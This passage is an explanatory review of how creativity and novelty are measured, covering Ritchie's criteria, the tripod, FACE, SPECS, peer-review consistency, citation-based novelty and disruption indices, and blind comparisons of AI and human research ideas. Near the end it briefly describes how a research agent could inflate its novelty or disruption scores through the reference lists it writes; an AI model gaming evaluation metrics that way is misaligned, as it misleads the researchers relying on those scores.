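| 9 | No | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Let R be the set of ten results, I the inspiring set, and R − I the eight results outside the inspiring set. Let V be the good results, whose value is at least γ, and U the untypical ones, whose typicality is at most β. The sign ∩ picks out the items that two sets share, and |X| is the number of items in X. In this notation, three of the criteria are:

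- Criterion 10a (most results are new): 1 − |R ∩ I| / |R| > θ
- Criterion 16 (most new results are good): |V ∩ (R − I)| / |R − I| > θ
- Criterion 18 (most new results are both good and untypical): |V ∩ U ∩ (R − I)| / |R − I| > θ

"Most" is right only if θ is 0.5, so this example uses that value, with γ = 0.7 and β = 0.3. Two of the ten compounds are in the inspiring set, so the program scores 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 on Criterion 10a, which is above θ, and passes. Of the eight new compounds, three (3, 6 and 8) are good, so it scores 3/8 = 0.375 on Criterion 16. Only compound 8 is also untypical, so it scores 1/8 = 0.125 on Criterion 18. The program fails both of these criteria.

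Lowering γ from 0.7 to 0.6 makes compounds 4 and 5 count as good, which raises Criterion 16 to 5/8 = 0.625, so the program passes even though it hasn't changed. Lamb and colleagues report that researchers who applied the criteria to real programs seldom knew which thresholds were appropriate, and that the results were very sensitive to the choice.

The criteria also reward consistency, which may be a mistake in research. The chemist would probably care most about compound 8, which works best and looks nothing like the usual catalysts, yet it gives the program a score of 1/8 on Criterion 18. If the program had not reported compounds 9 and 10, its score would have risen to 1/6. A program that found one excellent catalyst among a thousand useless compounds would score close to zero.

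A program also cannot meet all the criteria at once. Criterion 17 measures the share of new results that are good and typical, and with the threshold θ set at one half, no program can pass both it and Criterion 18. This is not a contradiction, because Ritchie (2001), in *Assessing Creativity*, an earlier version of the scheme, described the criteria as a repertoire to draw on. But someone has to choose which criteria matter, and that choice can determine whether a program is judged creative.

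A more serious weakness is that Criterion 10a excludes only exact copies from counting as new. If the program changed an atom in compound 1 without affecting the chemistry, the result would count as new. Ritchie acknowledged that the criteria do not account for outputs that resemble the inspiring set without copying it.

### Checking for a program that its designer has tuned

A designer can also build answers into a program without storing them as examples, by giving it rules that lead straight to them. Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001) proposed a way to measure this in *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity*. The evaluator removes a piece of the program's knowledge, runs the program again, and notes which good results it no longer produces. She then divides the number of lost results that were in the inspiring set by the number that were not.

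Suppose removing one rule from the catalyst program stops it from producing compounds 1, 2 and 3. Two were in the inspiring set and one was not, so the measure is 2/1 = 2. Any figure above 1 means the rule did more to reproduce known catalysts than to find new ones.

In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that developed concepts in set theory and number theory, and he claimed that some of them were new. Colton, Charnley and Pease reject that claim in *Computational Creativity Theory*, pointing out that AM had more rules for producing concepts than concepts it produced in any session. They contrast it with Colton's program HR, which produced thousands of concepts from a handful of rules.

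### Scoring how a program works

While developing HR, Colton looked only at the quality of its mathematics and was content with that. He changed his mind while building The Painting Fool, a program that makes pictures. In *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, Colton (2008) explains why with a story about two artists who each exhibit a canvas of apparently random dots. One says that each dot is a friend, with its colour showing how she feels about them and its position showing how close they are. The other says he dabbed the paint on at random. A visitor returns a week later to buy the painting about friendship, but cannot tell which one it is and buys neither. Colton thinks the visitor's decision is reasonable.

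Simon Colton proposed that observers will call a program creative only if they see skill, appreciation and imagination in its behaviour. He called these the creative tripod because a tripod falls over if a leg is missing. A painter without skill would produce nothing, one without appreciation would produce nothing of value, and one without imagination would produce pastiche. AARON, the painting program that the artist Harold Cohen developed over decades, lacks appreciation. It invents scenes and paints them well, but Cohen looked through its output each morning and decided what to keep.

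HR passes, with its measures of how interesting a concept is standing in for appreciation. As evidence of its imagination, Colton cites a conjecture that HR produced in ten minutes, starting with only the ability to multiply two numbers. The conjecture was that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. (A number is refactorable if the count of its divisors is one of its divisors. For example, nine has three divisors, and three divides nine.) Colton believes that nobody had made this conjecture before, although mathematicians already knew about refactorable numbers.

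The tripod concerns how a program appears to its audience, so its scores are easy to influence. Colton's team wrote The Painting Fool's website in the program's own voice and showed it laying down each stroke slowly. Based on anecdotes, Colton had the impression that people valued the pictures more after watching this. If so, better presentation raises a program's tripod score even when the program stays the same.

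Research may not need the tripod. In a position statement that outlines the full paper, *Creativity versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, Colton accepts that one can often measure the value of a scientific hypothesis without knowing where it came from. Unlike the visitor's two canvases, two samples of the same catalyst don't differ in worth because of their histories. In research, an idea's history matters mainly for deciding who or what contributed it.

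A later scheme of Colton's, the FACE model, is more useful for that purpose. Colton and colleagues divide a creative act into up to four kinds of product:

- an expression (E), such as one particular compound;
- a concept (C), meaning a procedure that generates expressions, such as a design rule that turns a reaction into a candidate catalyst;
- an aesthetic measure (A), meaning a way of scoring concepts and expressions;
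- framing information (F), meaning text that explains the work to people.

A program can also invent a method for producing any of these, which makes eight kinds of act in all. If the chemist supplies the design rule and the scoring method, and the agent finds a compound, it has contributed only E. If it also devises the rule, it has contributed C and E. A bar over a letter marks a step that somebody else performed, so an evaluator can see who did what.

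Turning that record into a score is harder. Colton and colleagues suggest several ways to do it and try them on AM and HR. The two programs tie on the number of kinds of product they create. HR scores higher on processes because it also proves and disproves its conjectures. AM scores higher on the share of its concepts that were interesting, though Colton and colleagues suspect that this only reflects how closely Lenat had tuned it.

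Their companion model, IDEA, deals with impact and fixes the weakness about near-copies. It assumes a measure of distance between any two creative acts and sets a lower and an upper limit on that distance. A program whose work all stays within the lower limit of the examples it was given is fine-tuned. A program that comes close to known work it was not given has reinvented something. A discovery is beyond the lower limit from all known work but within the upper limit of some of it, so people have a context in which to judge it. If everything a program does is beyond the upper limit, nobody can make sense of its work. This is a sensible account of novelty, but Colton and colleagues did not provide a general way to calculate the distance, which is where nearly all the difficulty lies.

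### Declaring the definition first

Jordanous took a different approach with SPECS, the Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems. It does not prescribe what creativity is. Jordanous (2016), in *The longer term value of creativity judgements in computational creativity*, summarises it in three steps:

1. Identify a definition of creativity that the system should satisfy.
2. Use that definition to state the standards for the evaluation.
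3. Test the system against those standards and report the results.

For researchers who have no definition ready, Jordanous offers fourteen components, which she drew from an analysis of the words that writers use about creativity. They fall roughly into three groups:

- the creator: general intellect, competence in the field, persistence, independence, and "intention and emotional involvement";
- the way of working: coping with uncertainty, making progress, trying varied ideas, thinking and evaluating, spontaneous or subconscious processing, and communicating with others;
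- the outcome: producing results at all, originality, and value.

The evaluator decides how much each component matters in the field and scores each one separately. Turning a list of words into a list of things to measure is somewhat risky, since people may write about "intention" because they are used to human creators. But separate scores let an evaluator leave "intention and emotional involvement" blank, say so, and report the rest.

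### What happened when researchers compared the schemes

In 2011 Jordanous tried four scoring methods on the same five programs, all from that year's computational creativity conference. DARCI made images to illustrate adjectives. The others generated stories, poems, film-style soundtracks and collages. Two judges rated them from seven-minute talks and short readings of the papers. Five years later, Jordanous added how often other papers had cited each one. The table gives the rankings, with 1 for the most creative and an equals sign for a tie.

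| Program | SPECS components | Judges' overall opinion | Ritchie's criteria | Creative tripod | Citations (excluding authors' own) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARCI | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2= | 13 (5) |
| Story generator | 2 | 3 | Not scored | 2= | 7 (3) |
| Poetry generator | 3= | 4= | 2 | 1 | 8 (8) |
| Soundtrack generator | 3= | 1 | Not scored | 4 | 5 (4) |
| Collage generator | 5 | 4= | 3 | 5 | 11 (3) |

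No two methods ranked the programs in the same order. DARCI did well throughout, and the collage generator did badly, but the soundtrack generator came first or next to last depending on the method. With two judges and five programs in different arts, some of this disagreement must be noise. Noise cannot explain all of it, because Jordanous calculated the tripod scores from ratings the judges had already given for SPECS. The same ratings put DARCI first under one method and the poetry generator first under the other, so the difference came from which components counted and how she combined them.

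Missing information most affected the criteria based on the inspiring set, and Jordanous could not score two of the programs on them at all. Of the other three, DARCI passed two of the ten criteria that applied to it, the poetry generator one of seven, and the collage generator one of eight. Jordanous ranked them by the proportion passed, which put DARCI first, but ranking them by the fewest failures would have put it last.

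Citations did not settle the matter either. The soundtrack generator, the judges' favourite, had the fewest citations. Other researchers cited the poetry generator most, though the judges had ranked it joint last. This is weak evidence against the judges because, as Jordanous says, a citation count depends on much besides creativity.

Jordanous (2014), in *Stepping Back to Progress Forwards*, asked people who build programs for musical improvisation to assess five methods of evaluating creativity. They considered how correct and useful the results were, how faithfully the method modelled creativity, how easy it was to use, and how widely it applied. Two of them ranked all five methods. Al Biles put SPECS first, the tripod second and FACE last. Bob Keller put Ritchie's criteria first, SPECS second and the tripod last. They agreed only in placing a plain survey of people's opinions fourth.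 Jordanous hid the names of the methods, a sensible precaution because SPECS is her own, but two rankings cannot show that SPECS is better.

In comments on the opinion surveys, some participants said they had probably rated how much they liked the music, and several asked for a definition of creativity before answering. When people are asked "how creative is this?", they therefore seem to answer several different questions.

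### A program that should have failed

Researchers can also test a scoring scheme by applying it to something that nobody would call creative. Ventura's 2008 paper, *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, describes an imaginary program called RASTER, whose task is to produce recognisable black-and-white pictures. It fills a grid of 450 by 350 pixels at random, picks a random picture from the web, converts it to black and white, and compares the two. If they are nearly the same, RASTER outputs its grid. Otherwise it tries again.

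As the required match becomes stricter, all of RASTER's outputs become recognisable, so their average value and the share of good results both approach 1. Ventura gives RASTER no inspiring set to copy from, so it also scores 1 for novelty. The other fifteen criteria duplicate these three, cannot apply, or become trivial, partly because typicality and value are the same for this task. RASTER therefore passes every criterion that is still meaningful. Ventura adds that it also meets all three requirements of the tripod, because it searches at random (imagination), compares pictures (appreciation) and makes them (skill).

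Ventura suggests two fixes. One is to require a variety of passes, but RASTER passes three out of three, so this helps only if an evaluator also penalises criteria that do not apply. The other, which works better, is to measure efficiency by dividing the number of finished results by the total number of finished results and discarded attempts. The chance that one random grid exactly matches one given picture is about 1 in a number with more than 47,000 digits, so RASTER's efficiency is effectively zero.

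Ventura considers and rejects a simpler objection, that RASTER's pictures are not novel. In the strict limit, every picture RASTER produces is a black-and-white copy of one already on the web. These pictures count as novel only because Ventura leaves the web out of the inspiring set, on the grounds that it does not guide the random search. But RASTER uses the web to choose which grids to keep. If the inspiring set included the web's pictures, Criterion 10a would fall from 1 to 0. RASTER still shows that the criteria are not sufficient, but it also shows how much the scores depend on what the evaluator includes in the inspiring set.

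### Can a score be valid if people disagree about what it measures?

A score is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. A ruler gives valid lengths because we agree on what length is and can check one ruler against another. Jordanous found no such "ground truth" for creativity, so we have nothing to check a creativity score against.

One response is to rely on agreement among experts. In Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique, specialists rate a set of works independently, without any criteria. Lamb and colleagues report that the specialists usually agree well if they are expert enough. This agreement shows that the ratings are reliable, meaning that other experts would give much the same ones. It does not show that the ratings measure creativity, because the experts could all be responding to polish instead.

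SPECS answers the problem by making the score conditional on a stated definition of creativity. The evaluator claims only that an agent scores so much on that definition, not that it is creative, so someone who rejects the definition can still accept the measurement. Declaring the definition in advance also deals with a complaint from Oliver Bown, another researcher in the field, that Colton's tripod leaves skill, appreciation and imagination undefined, so a programmer can call almost any feature of a program imagination. Ventura did much the same with RASTER.

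The procedure is especially helpful where people disagree about consciousness. A philosopher who thinks that creators need conscious intentions can include that requirement in the first step. She will then have no test for it in the second step, which shows exactly where the evaluation stops. Someone who leaves consciousness out can complete all three steps, and they need not disagree about the results.

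SPECS cannot stop a researcher from declaring a definition that suits her program. It also makes some results harder to compare, since scores under different definitions do not belong on one scale. A precise definition may still be a bad one. Ritchie's criteria are explicit, and RASTER passes them. It therefore seems wise to add a step to SPECS in which researchers test their declared standards on an obviously uncreative program before relying on them to judge an interesting one. Separate scores for novelty and value are sounder than scores for creativity as a whole, because critics can dispute something definite, such as a named reference set or a measured yield.

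### From the inspiring set to the training corpus

Ritchie noted in 2001 that a program's training data could serve as its inspiring set. He thought this would make the criteria easier to apply, because the designer of a learning program has an exact record of the examples. For a modern research agent, the set would be the enormous amount of text used to train the underlying model, and only the model's developer can search all of it.

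At that size, some of the criteria are no longer informative. Almost any new paragraph differs by a few words from everything in the corpus, so an agent would score close to 1 on Criterion 10a by rephrasing an old paper. Evaluators need a measure of distance, as in IDEA, and automated comparison with the literature is one attempt at this. Typicality is not very informative either. In 2001 it was an achievement for a program to produce something recognisable as a poem, but a language model produces text that looks like a research paper whether or not it contains any research.

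An agent also has inspiring material from outside its training: the papers it opened during the run, the search results it used to check its answers, and whatever the chemist typed. An evaluator can find all of this in a complete log. RASTER is a good reason to include material that an agent used only to accept or reject its own ideas, since an agent that guesses until it matches a published answer has not discovered that answer.

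The test for tuning partly applies to the agent. Removing one rule from the catalyst program and running it again is easy, but removing one document from a training corpus means retraining the model, which takes far too much computation to do for every document that might matter. The evaluator can still withhold a paper that the agent read during the run, or a hint from the chemist's instructions, and see whether the agent proposes the same compound. If it does, the agent did not need that paper or hint, though it may have seen the same idea in training.

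Discarded attempts need recording too. An agent may try thousands of compounds and report one, and a chemist who sees only the report cannot tell a good method from a very long search. Ventura's ratio of finished results to all attempts is easy to calculate if the log is complete, and it gives a low score to searches like RASTER's.

People often step in while an agent is working. Ritchie's formalism cannot describe a user who watches a run and steers it, but FACE can at least mark the user's contribution with a bar. If a chemist sees the first ten compounds and tells the agent to avoid palladium, and the eleventh compound works, she supplied part of the design rule even though the agent proposed the compound.

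## How well do peer review and citation measures detect novelty in human research?

The chemist who wants to know whether her agent's compound is new will probably send a paper to a journal, read the referees' reports, and count the citations some years later, rather than use Ritchie's criteria. Scientists have long judged one another's work this way, and nobody doubts that human authors are conscious, so human research is a good place to find out how accurate these methods are. If two referees cannot agree on whether a person's paper is new, their disagreement about an AI's paper need not have anything to do with the AI's mind.

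### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which an American medical school asked for research ideas on diseases of the hormone system and received 150 short proposals. The organisers recruited 142 of the school's researchers and gave each 15 proposals at random, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

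Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian label each proposal with terms from the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. They measured novelty as the share of a proposal's pairs of terms that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. A proposal with twelve terms, about the average, has 66 pairs. In a straight-line fit, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The line fits badly, though, because scores rose with novelty at the low end and the penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth. This estimate used only the 689 scores for proposals from inside the university, because the statistical controls required details about the authors.

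Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, by about one point across the whole range, so a proposal's score depended partly on its readers' expertise. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts see more of a proposal's faults.

The experiment does not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse bets. The evaluators also rated impact, so they may have noticed what was new and discounted it rather than missed it.

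Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found the opposite for finished papers. They studied about 27,000 submissions to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals, and scored each paper's novelty by the unusual combinations in its reference list. Editors accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. Most of this preference came from the editors. In the combined data, referees' recommendations hardly varied with novelty, and referees disagreed no more about novel papers than about others. Among *Cell* submissions that referees had rated equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 18.1 points more often than the least novel fifth.

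Teplitskiy and colleagues could calculate novelty only for manuscripts that were eventually published, so about half of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected are missing from their data. If novel papers have more trouble finding a second journal, the missing manuscripts are disproportionately novel and the 5.9-point advantage is too large.

The two studies also used different measures of novelty, so they may not have measured the same quality. But both findings could be correct, because the studies looked at different stages of research. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to Gross and Bergstrom's model in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021). In this model, an idea can surprise reviewers only if they think beforehand that it is probably false. A grant applicant has no results to change their minds, so a surprising idea scores badly. A finished paper does have results,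 and reviewers value it more the further those results shift their beliefs. Reviewers who like novelty and have no bias would therefore reject it in grant competitions and favour it in journals.

This account fits both findings, but neither study tested it. A proper test would need the same ideas judged before and after the experiments. The account suggests that the same chemists could judge an agent's untested proposal and its finished catalyst quite differently.

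Liang, Mao and Li studied about 700,000 publications and found that more novel papers took longer to get through review (summarised in Information Matters, 2022).

### When two committees review the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, the programme chairs of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, each sent about a tenth of their submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

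| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Split expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

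The committees did better than chance, but half of each accepted list would have changed with different reviewers. The 2021 figure slightly overstates agreement because 118 of the 882 papers were withdrawn by their authors after they saw the reviews, and these count as agreements. Without them, the committees split on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%.

Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into a part shared by all of the paper's reviewers, a part for the reviewer's general generosity, and a part for the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correction for generosity, about half of the variation was personal opinion. Cortes and Lawrence also warn that agreement alone does not make the scores correct, which is equally true of Amabile's expert panels.

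Those figures are for overall quality, and agreement about novelty seems to be lower. In 2014 reviewers also answered a yes-or-no question about whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact. The two committees' answers correlated at 0.27. Part of the gap may be because a yes-or-no answer carries less information than a ten-point score. But agreement was also low on a ten-point novelty scale in *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026). Pairs of experts rated 98 research ideas from a dataset that includes some ideas from a language model. They gave the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point 49.1% of the time. Two people picking numbers from one to ten at random would do so 10% and 28% of the time.

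Some of this disagreement is about what kind of novelty matters. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) describes a submission for which half the reviewers looked at the method, the other half looked at the application, and the two groups reached opposite conclusions. Some arises because reviewers know different literatures and so compare a submission with different earlier work. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked organisers about split decisions, one explanation was that one committee had found a close earlier paper and the other had not.

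*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes the general point that low agreement between reviewers limits how well any other measure can agree with them. Suppose each score is a shared judgement plus independent personal opinion. If two scores correlate at ρ, even a perfect measure of the shared judgement would correlate with either score at only √ρ. For ρ = 0.27 the maximum is about 0.52, so a novelty measure that correlated at 0.5 with such reviewers' scores would be close to the maximum.

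### Is reviewing getting noisier?

Two studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about whether reviewing has become noisier. Both use public scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend from 2017 to 2025. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for the 2027 conference, whose reviews appeared in 2026.

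The difference comes mostly from timing. Huang used final scores, while Arbuzov and colleagues used scores from before the reviewers had seen one another's reviews. They also found no clear trend in final scores. During discussion, reviewers often raise a score that is lower than the others, which improves agreement. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated those changes without adding new information about the papers, agreement rose, but the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7% for 2025. Real discussions can also correct mistakes, which the simulation leaves out. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Discussion seems to bring reviewers on one committee closer to each other without bringing them much closer to the other committee. Anyone measuring agreement about novelty should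 therefore collect ratings before the raters talk.

Between 2023 and 2025, reviewers disagreed about each paper roughly as much as before, so the first-round decline does not mean that they became careless. Fewer papers stood out, so the same amount of disagreement made it harder to tell papers apart.

### What else gets into a novelty rating?

ICLR's review forms for 2022 and 2023 asked reviewers directly about novelty, but each question combined it with significance. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, took the 100 papers with the highest and the 100 with the lowest ratings among those on which reviewers agreed. The high or low rating matched the accept or reject decision 93.5% of the time for technical novelty and 97.0% of the time for empirical novelty.

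These are extreme cases, so the match must be looser for ordinary papers. Reviewers may have rejected papers because they were not new, or they may have given papers they disliked low marks on everything. Either way, novelty and significance are different things and need separate scores on a review form.

How authors present their work may also affect how reviewers judge it. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compared the language authors used to promote 15,328 *Nature Communications* papers with the published reviews. Stronger promotion was associated with more favourable reviews for highly novel papers, and with more disagreement about novelty for moderately novel ones. The study is correlational and covers only accepted papers, so it cannot show that promotion influenced reviewers.

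### Unusual combinations in the reference list

Citation measures avoid asking anyone's opinion. The most widely used one, which Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced in 2013, treats a paper as a combination of the journals it cites. Teplitskiy and colleagues used it, and they describe how to calculate it. For every pair of journals in the reference list, count how many papers that year cited both. Then shuffle the citations at random many times, while keeping the number that each journal gives and receives the same, and count again. The score for the pair is

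z = (observed count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

Suppose four papers cite both a catalysis journal and an insect-physiology journal, while the shuffled literature gives an average of ten with a standard deviation of two. Then z = (4 − 10)/2 = −3, so the pair is rarer than expected by chance. Two catalysis journals might have a z of +30. A paper that cites five journals has ten pairs. Its novelty is the 10th-percentile score, which is near that of its most unusual pair, and its conventionality is the median score. At the 49 journals, the papers that did best generally combined a few unusual pairs with a mostly conventional list.

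Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan count only pairs of journals that no earlier reference list contained. They weight each new pair by how different the journals are:

novelty = sum over new pairs of (1 − similarity of the two journals).

Similarity is 1 for journals that authors always cite alongside the same other journals, and 0 for journals with no such overlap. A paper with two new pairs, of similarity 0.9 and 0.2, scores 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. A pair counts only if later papers use it again within three years, so nobody can calculate the score at publication.

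Wang and colleagues found that papers with high novelty scores had more variable citation counts and were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years, though they did better later. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, concludes that short citation windows can miss the value of novel work. The novel papers also appeared in journals with lower impact factors, which seems to contradict Teplitskiy and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues studied only published papers. Researchers may have sent unusual work to less prominent journals first, or prominent journals may have rejected it.

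Both measures use the journals a paper cites as a crude stand-in for its ideas. If the agent's compound is like nothing in the literature but the paper cites only the usual catalysis journals, the paper scores as conventional. It may score as novel if the chemist also cites an insect-physiology paper to explain why the reaction matters to farmers. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023), in *Tracing the Endless Scientific Frontier in Publication Text*, object that such measures overlap with interdisciplinarity, and that authors sometimes cite work that hardly influenced them.

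### Do the measures agree with experts?

In 2019 Lutz Bornmann and colleagues compared both measures with tags, such as "new finding", that biologists had attached to papers on the recommendation service F1000Prime. The measure from Uzzi's group mostly behaved as Bornmann's team expected, but the one from Wang's group did so for only some tags.

*Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) repeats the comparison with a measure based on the text of papers. The text measure rose with every novelty tag that experts assigned, while the results for Uzzi's measure were less favourable. This is some evidence that text captures novelty better than reference lists do, though the people who ran the test had also designed the text measure, and their results were clearest when they used a stricter setting of it.

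Shibayama, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators* that researchers choose novelty indicators largely because they are easy to calculate, and that most attempts to validate them rely on weak proxies.

A much larger comparison finished in 2026. RAND Europe ran the *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* with the University of Sussex and other partners, and Anajama (2026) reports the outcome in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot novel research*. Over 41,000 experts rated the novelty of 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines, and thirty teams tried to predict the ratings. A system that uses AI to read full texts and references came closest. Sarah Otner, who led the project, said the aim was to model what "noisy, disagreeable humans do". The organisers did not define novelty in advance, so that experts could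 count new theories, methods, datasets or combinations. The ratings are therefore broad, but a winning tool predicts what experts call novel, including any other qualities they associate with the word.

### The disruption index

The disruption index, or CD index, looks at what happens after publication. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed it in 2017. The idea is that a paper is disruptive if later authors cite it and stop citing the work it built on. Take the later papers that cite either the paper in question or at least one of its references, and sort them:

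- nᵢ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references;
- nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references;
- nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ),

which runs from −1 to 1. The common version, CD₅, counts citations in the first five years. Suppose the chemist's paper has three references, and eight later papers cite it or them.

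| Later papers | Cite the catalyst paper? | Cite any of its references? | Count towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Yes | No | nᵢ = 4 |
| E | Yes | Yes | nⱼ = 1 |
| F, G, H | No | Yes | nₖ = 3 |

So D = (4 − 1)/(4 + 1 + 3) = 0.375, which makes the paper fairly disruptive. Suppose one of the three references described a standard laboratory method, and 3,000 papers cited it without citing the catalyst paper. Then D = 3/3,005, or about 0.001, although nothing about the catalyst has changed. Some researchers therefore leave out nₖ, which gives 3/5 = 0.6 in both cases. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) argues that several such definitions are equally defensible at first sight and may not give similar results.

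The index also depends on how other people cite the paper. If nobody cites the catalyst paper but people keep citing its references, D is zero, however new the compound is.

Missing data can distort the index even more. If the database has lost the paper's three references, no paper can appear to cite them, so all five citing papers count towards nᵢ and D = 5/5 = 1, the maximum. *Dimensions* (2023), which calculated the index from the database of that name, found that 13 million of the database's records had no references and that these produced an excess of high scores.

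In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that the average CD₅, a citation measure of disruptiveness, had fallen over several decades for papers and patents. Many people took this to mean that science was becoming less innovative. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the decline to records with no references. In random samples of these records, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did list references in the original documents. Excluding records with no references eliminated the decline for papers and reduced it for patents.

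*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the finding and lists dozens of other studies that report a decline. Many of these also use citation databases, so they may share the same fault. A study of 11,000 Japanese woodblock prints avoids it by comparing images and still finds that disruptiveness fell, although it stayed stable within particular schools. This suggests that a decline can occur without citation errors, but it is weak evidence about chemistry or physics. The artefact is real, and researchers still dispute how much of the decline in papers, if any, remains after correcting for it.

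### Using these methods on an AI's work

The acceptance of a research agent's paper is fairly weak evidence that the paper is good. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, one accepted 14.9% of those the other rejected. If an agent submits ten papers that one committee would reject, and each has an independent 14.9% chance with another committee, the probability that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.851¹⁰, or about 80%. A laboratory that announces an acceptance should therefore also report how many papers its agent submitted.

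Adding reviewers makes scores more reliable, but slowly. If two reviews of a paper correlate at ρ, the averages of two separate panels of k reviewers correlate at kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With the 0.19 that Arbuzov and colleagues estimate for ICLR 2027, three reviewers per panel give about 0.41, and reaching 0.8 takes about seventeen. Few evaluators can recruit seventeen experts per paper. Comparing a hundred AI papers with a hundred human ones is easier, because personal opinions about individual papers tend to cancel in the group averages, but biases that reviewers share do not. If polished or promotional writing raises novelty scores, and a language model writes that way by default, its papers would consistently score higher than their novelty warrants.

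A chemist who wants to judge an agent's paper by its citations has to wait years. The CD₅ of a paper that an agent writes in December 2026 will not be complete until the end of 2031, and by then the developer will have replaced the agent many times.

Reference lists are a further problem because a research agent usually writes its own. It can raise its score on either journal-pair measure by citing a paper from a distant field, and its disruption score by leaving out the work it relied on. A poor literature search has the same effect, even without any intent to deceive. An evaluator can guard against this by building the reference set herself and reporting its cut-off date.

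Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers score originality, significance, rigour and clarity separately, and that the organisers decide openly how to combine the scores. For the catalyst, the chemist could ask one group of experts to name the closest earlier compound and say how the catalyst differs from it. She could ask a second group only whether the catalyst is worth making.

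## Do experts find AI-written research ideas and papers novel?

The referees who rate the chemist's paper may know or suspect that an agent wrote it. If that changes their ratings, the scores partly measure their opinion of AI. Researchers who compare AI work with human work therefore usually rely on blind review, but removing the author's name isn't enough to hide the source.

### Does it matter who readers think wrote the work?

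*LLM or Human?* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which readers with expertise in machine learning judged abstracts that people had written, that language models had written, or that models had edited. The readers struggled to tell which were which, yet their ratings varied with what they believed about AI's involvement. They formed these beliefs themselves, so their opinions of the abstracts may have partly shaped the beliefs. For example, a reader who finds an abstract bland may conclude that a machine wrote it. The experiment still comes fairly close to an ideal test, which would give everyone the same abstract, tell half of them that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did, and compare the ratings.

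Wording also affects ratings. The same readers preferred abstracts that a model had edited to those written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. Times Higher Education's *AI-authored abstracts ‘more authentic’ than human-written ones* reports a similar result from the University of Waterloo, where peer reviewers rated human abstracts paraphrased by an AI much higher than those written without AI help. Paraphrasing should not change the research, so the difference in ratings probably came from the prose alone.

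These ratings were about qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness, so they are only indirect evidence about novelty. Still, a fair comparison of AI and human ideas should hide the source of each idea and make the writing similar.

### A hundred researchers and an idea generator

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, studied ideas in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text. They limited the ideas to new ways of prompting a language model, on seven topics such as reducing social bias and making answers more factual. Forty-nine researchers each wrote one proposal within ten days for $300, and the five best would earn a $1,000 bonus. They spent 5.5 hours on average.

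An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, wrote 49 proposals on the same mix of topics. A third set of 49 also came from the agent, but the study's first author selected them by hand. Every proposal used the same template, covering the problem, the proposed method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and the first author checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small trial, experts trying to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

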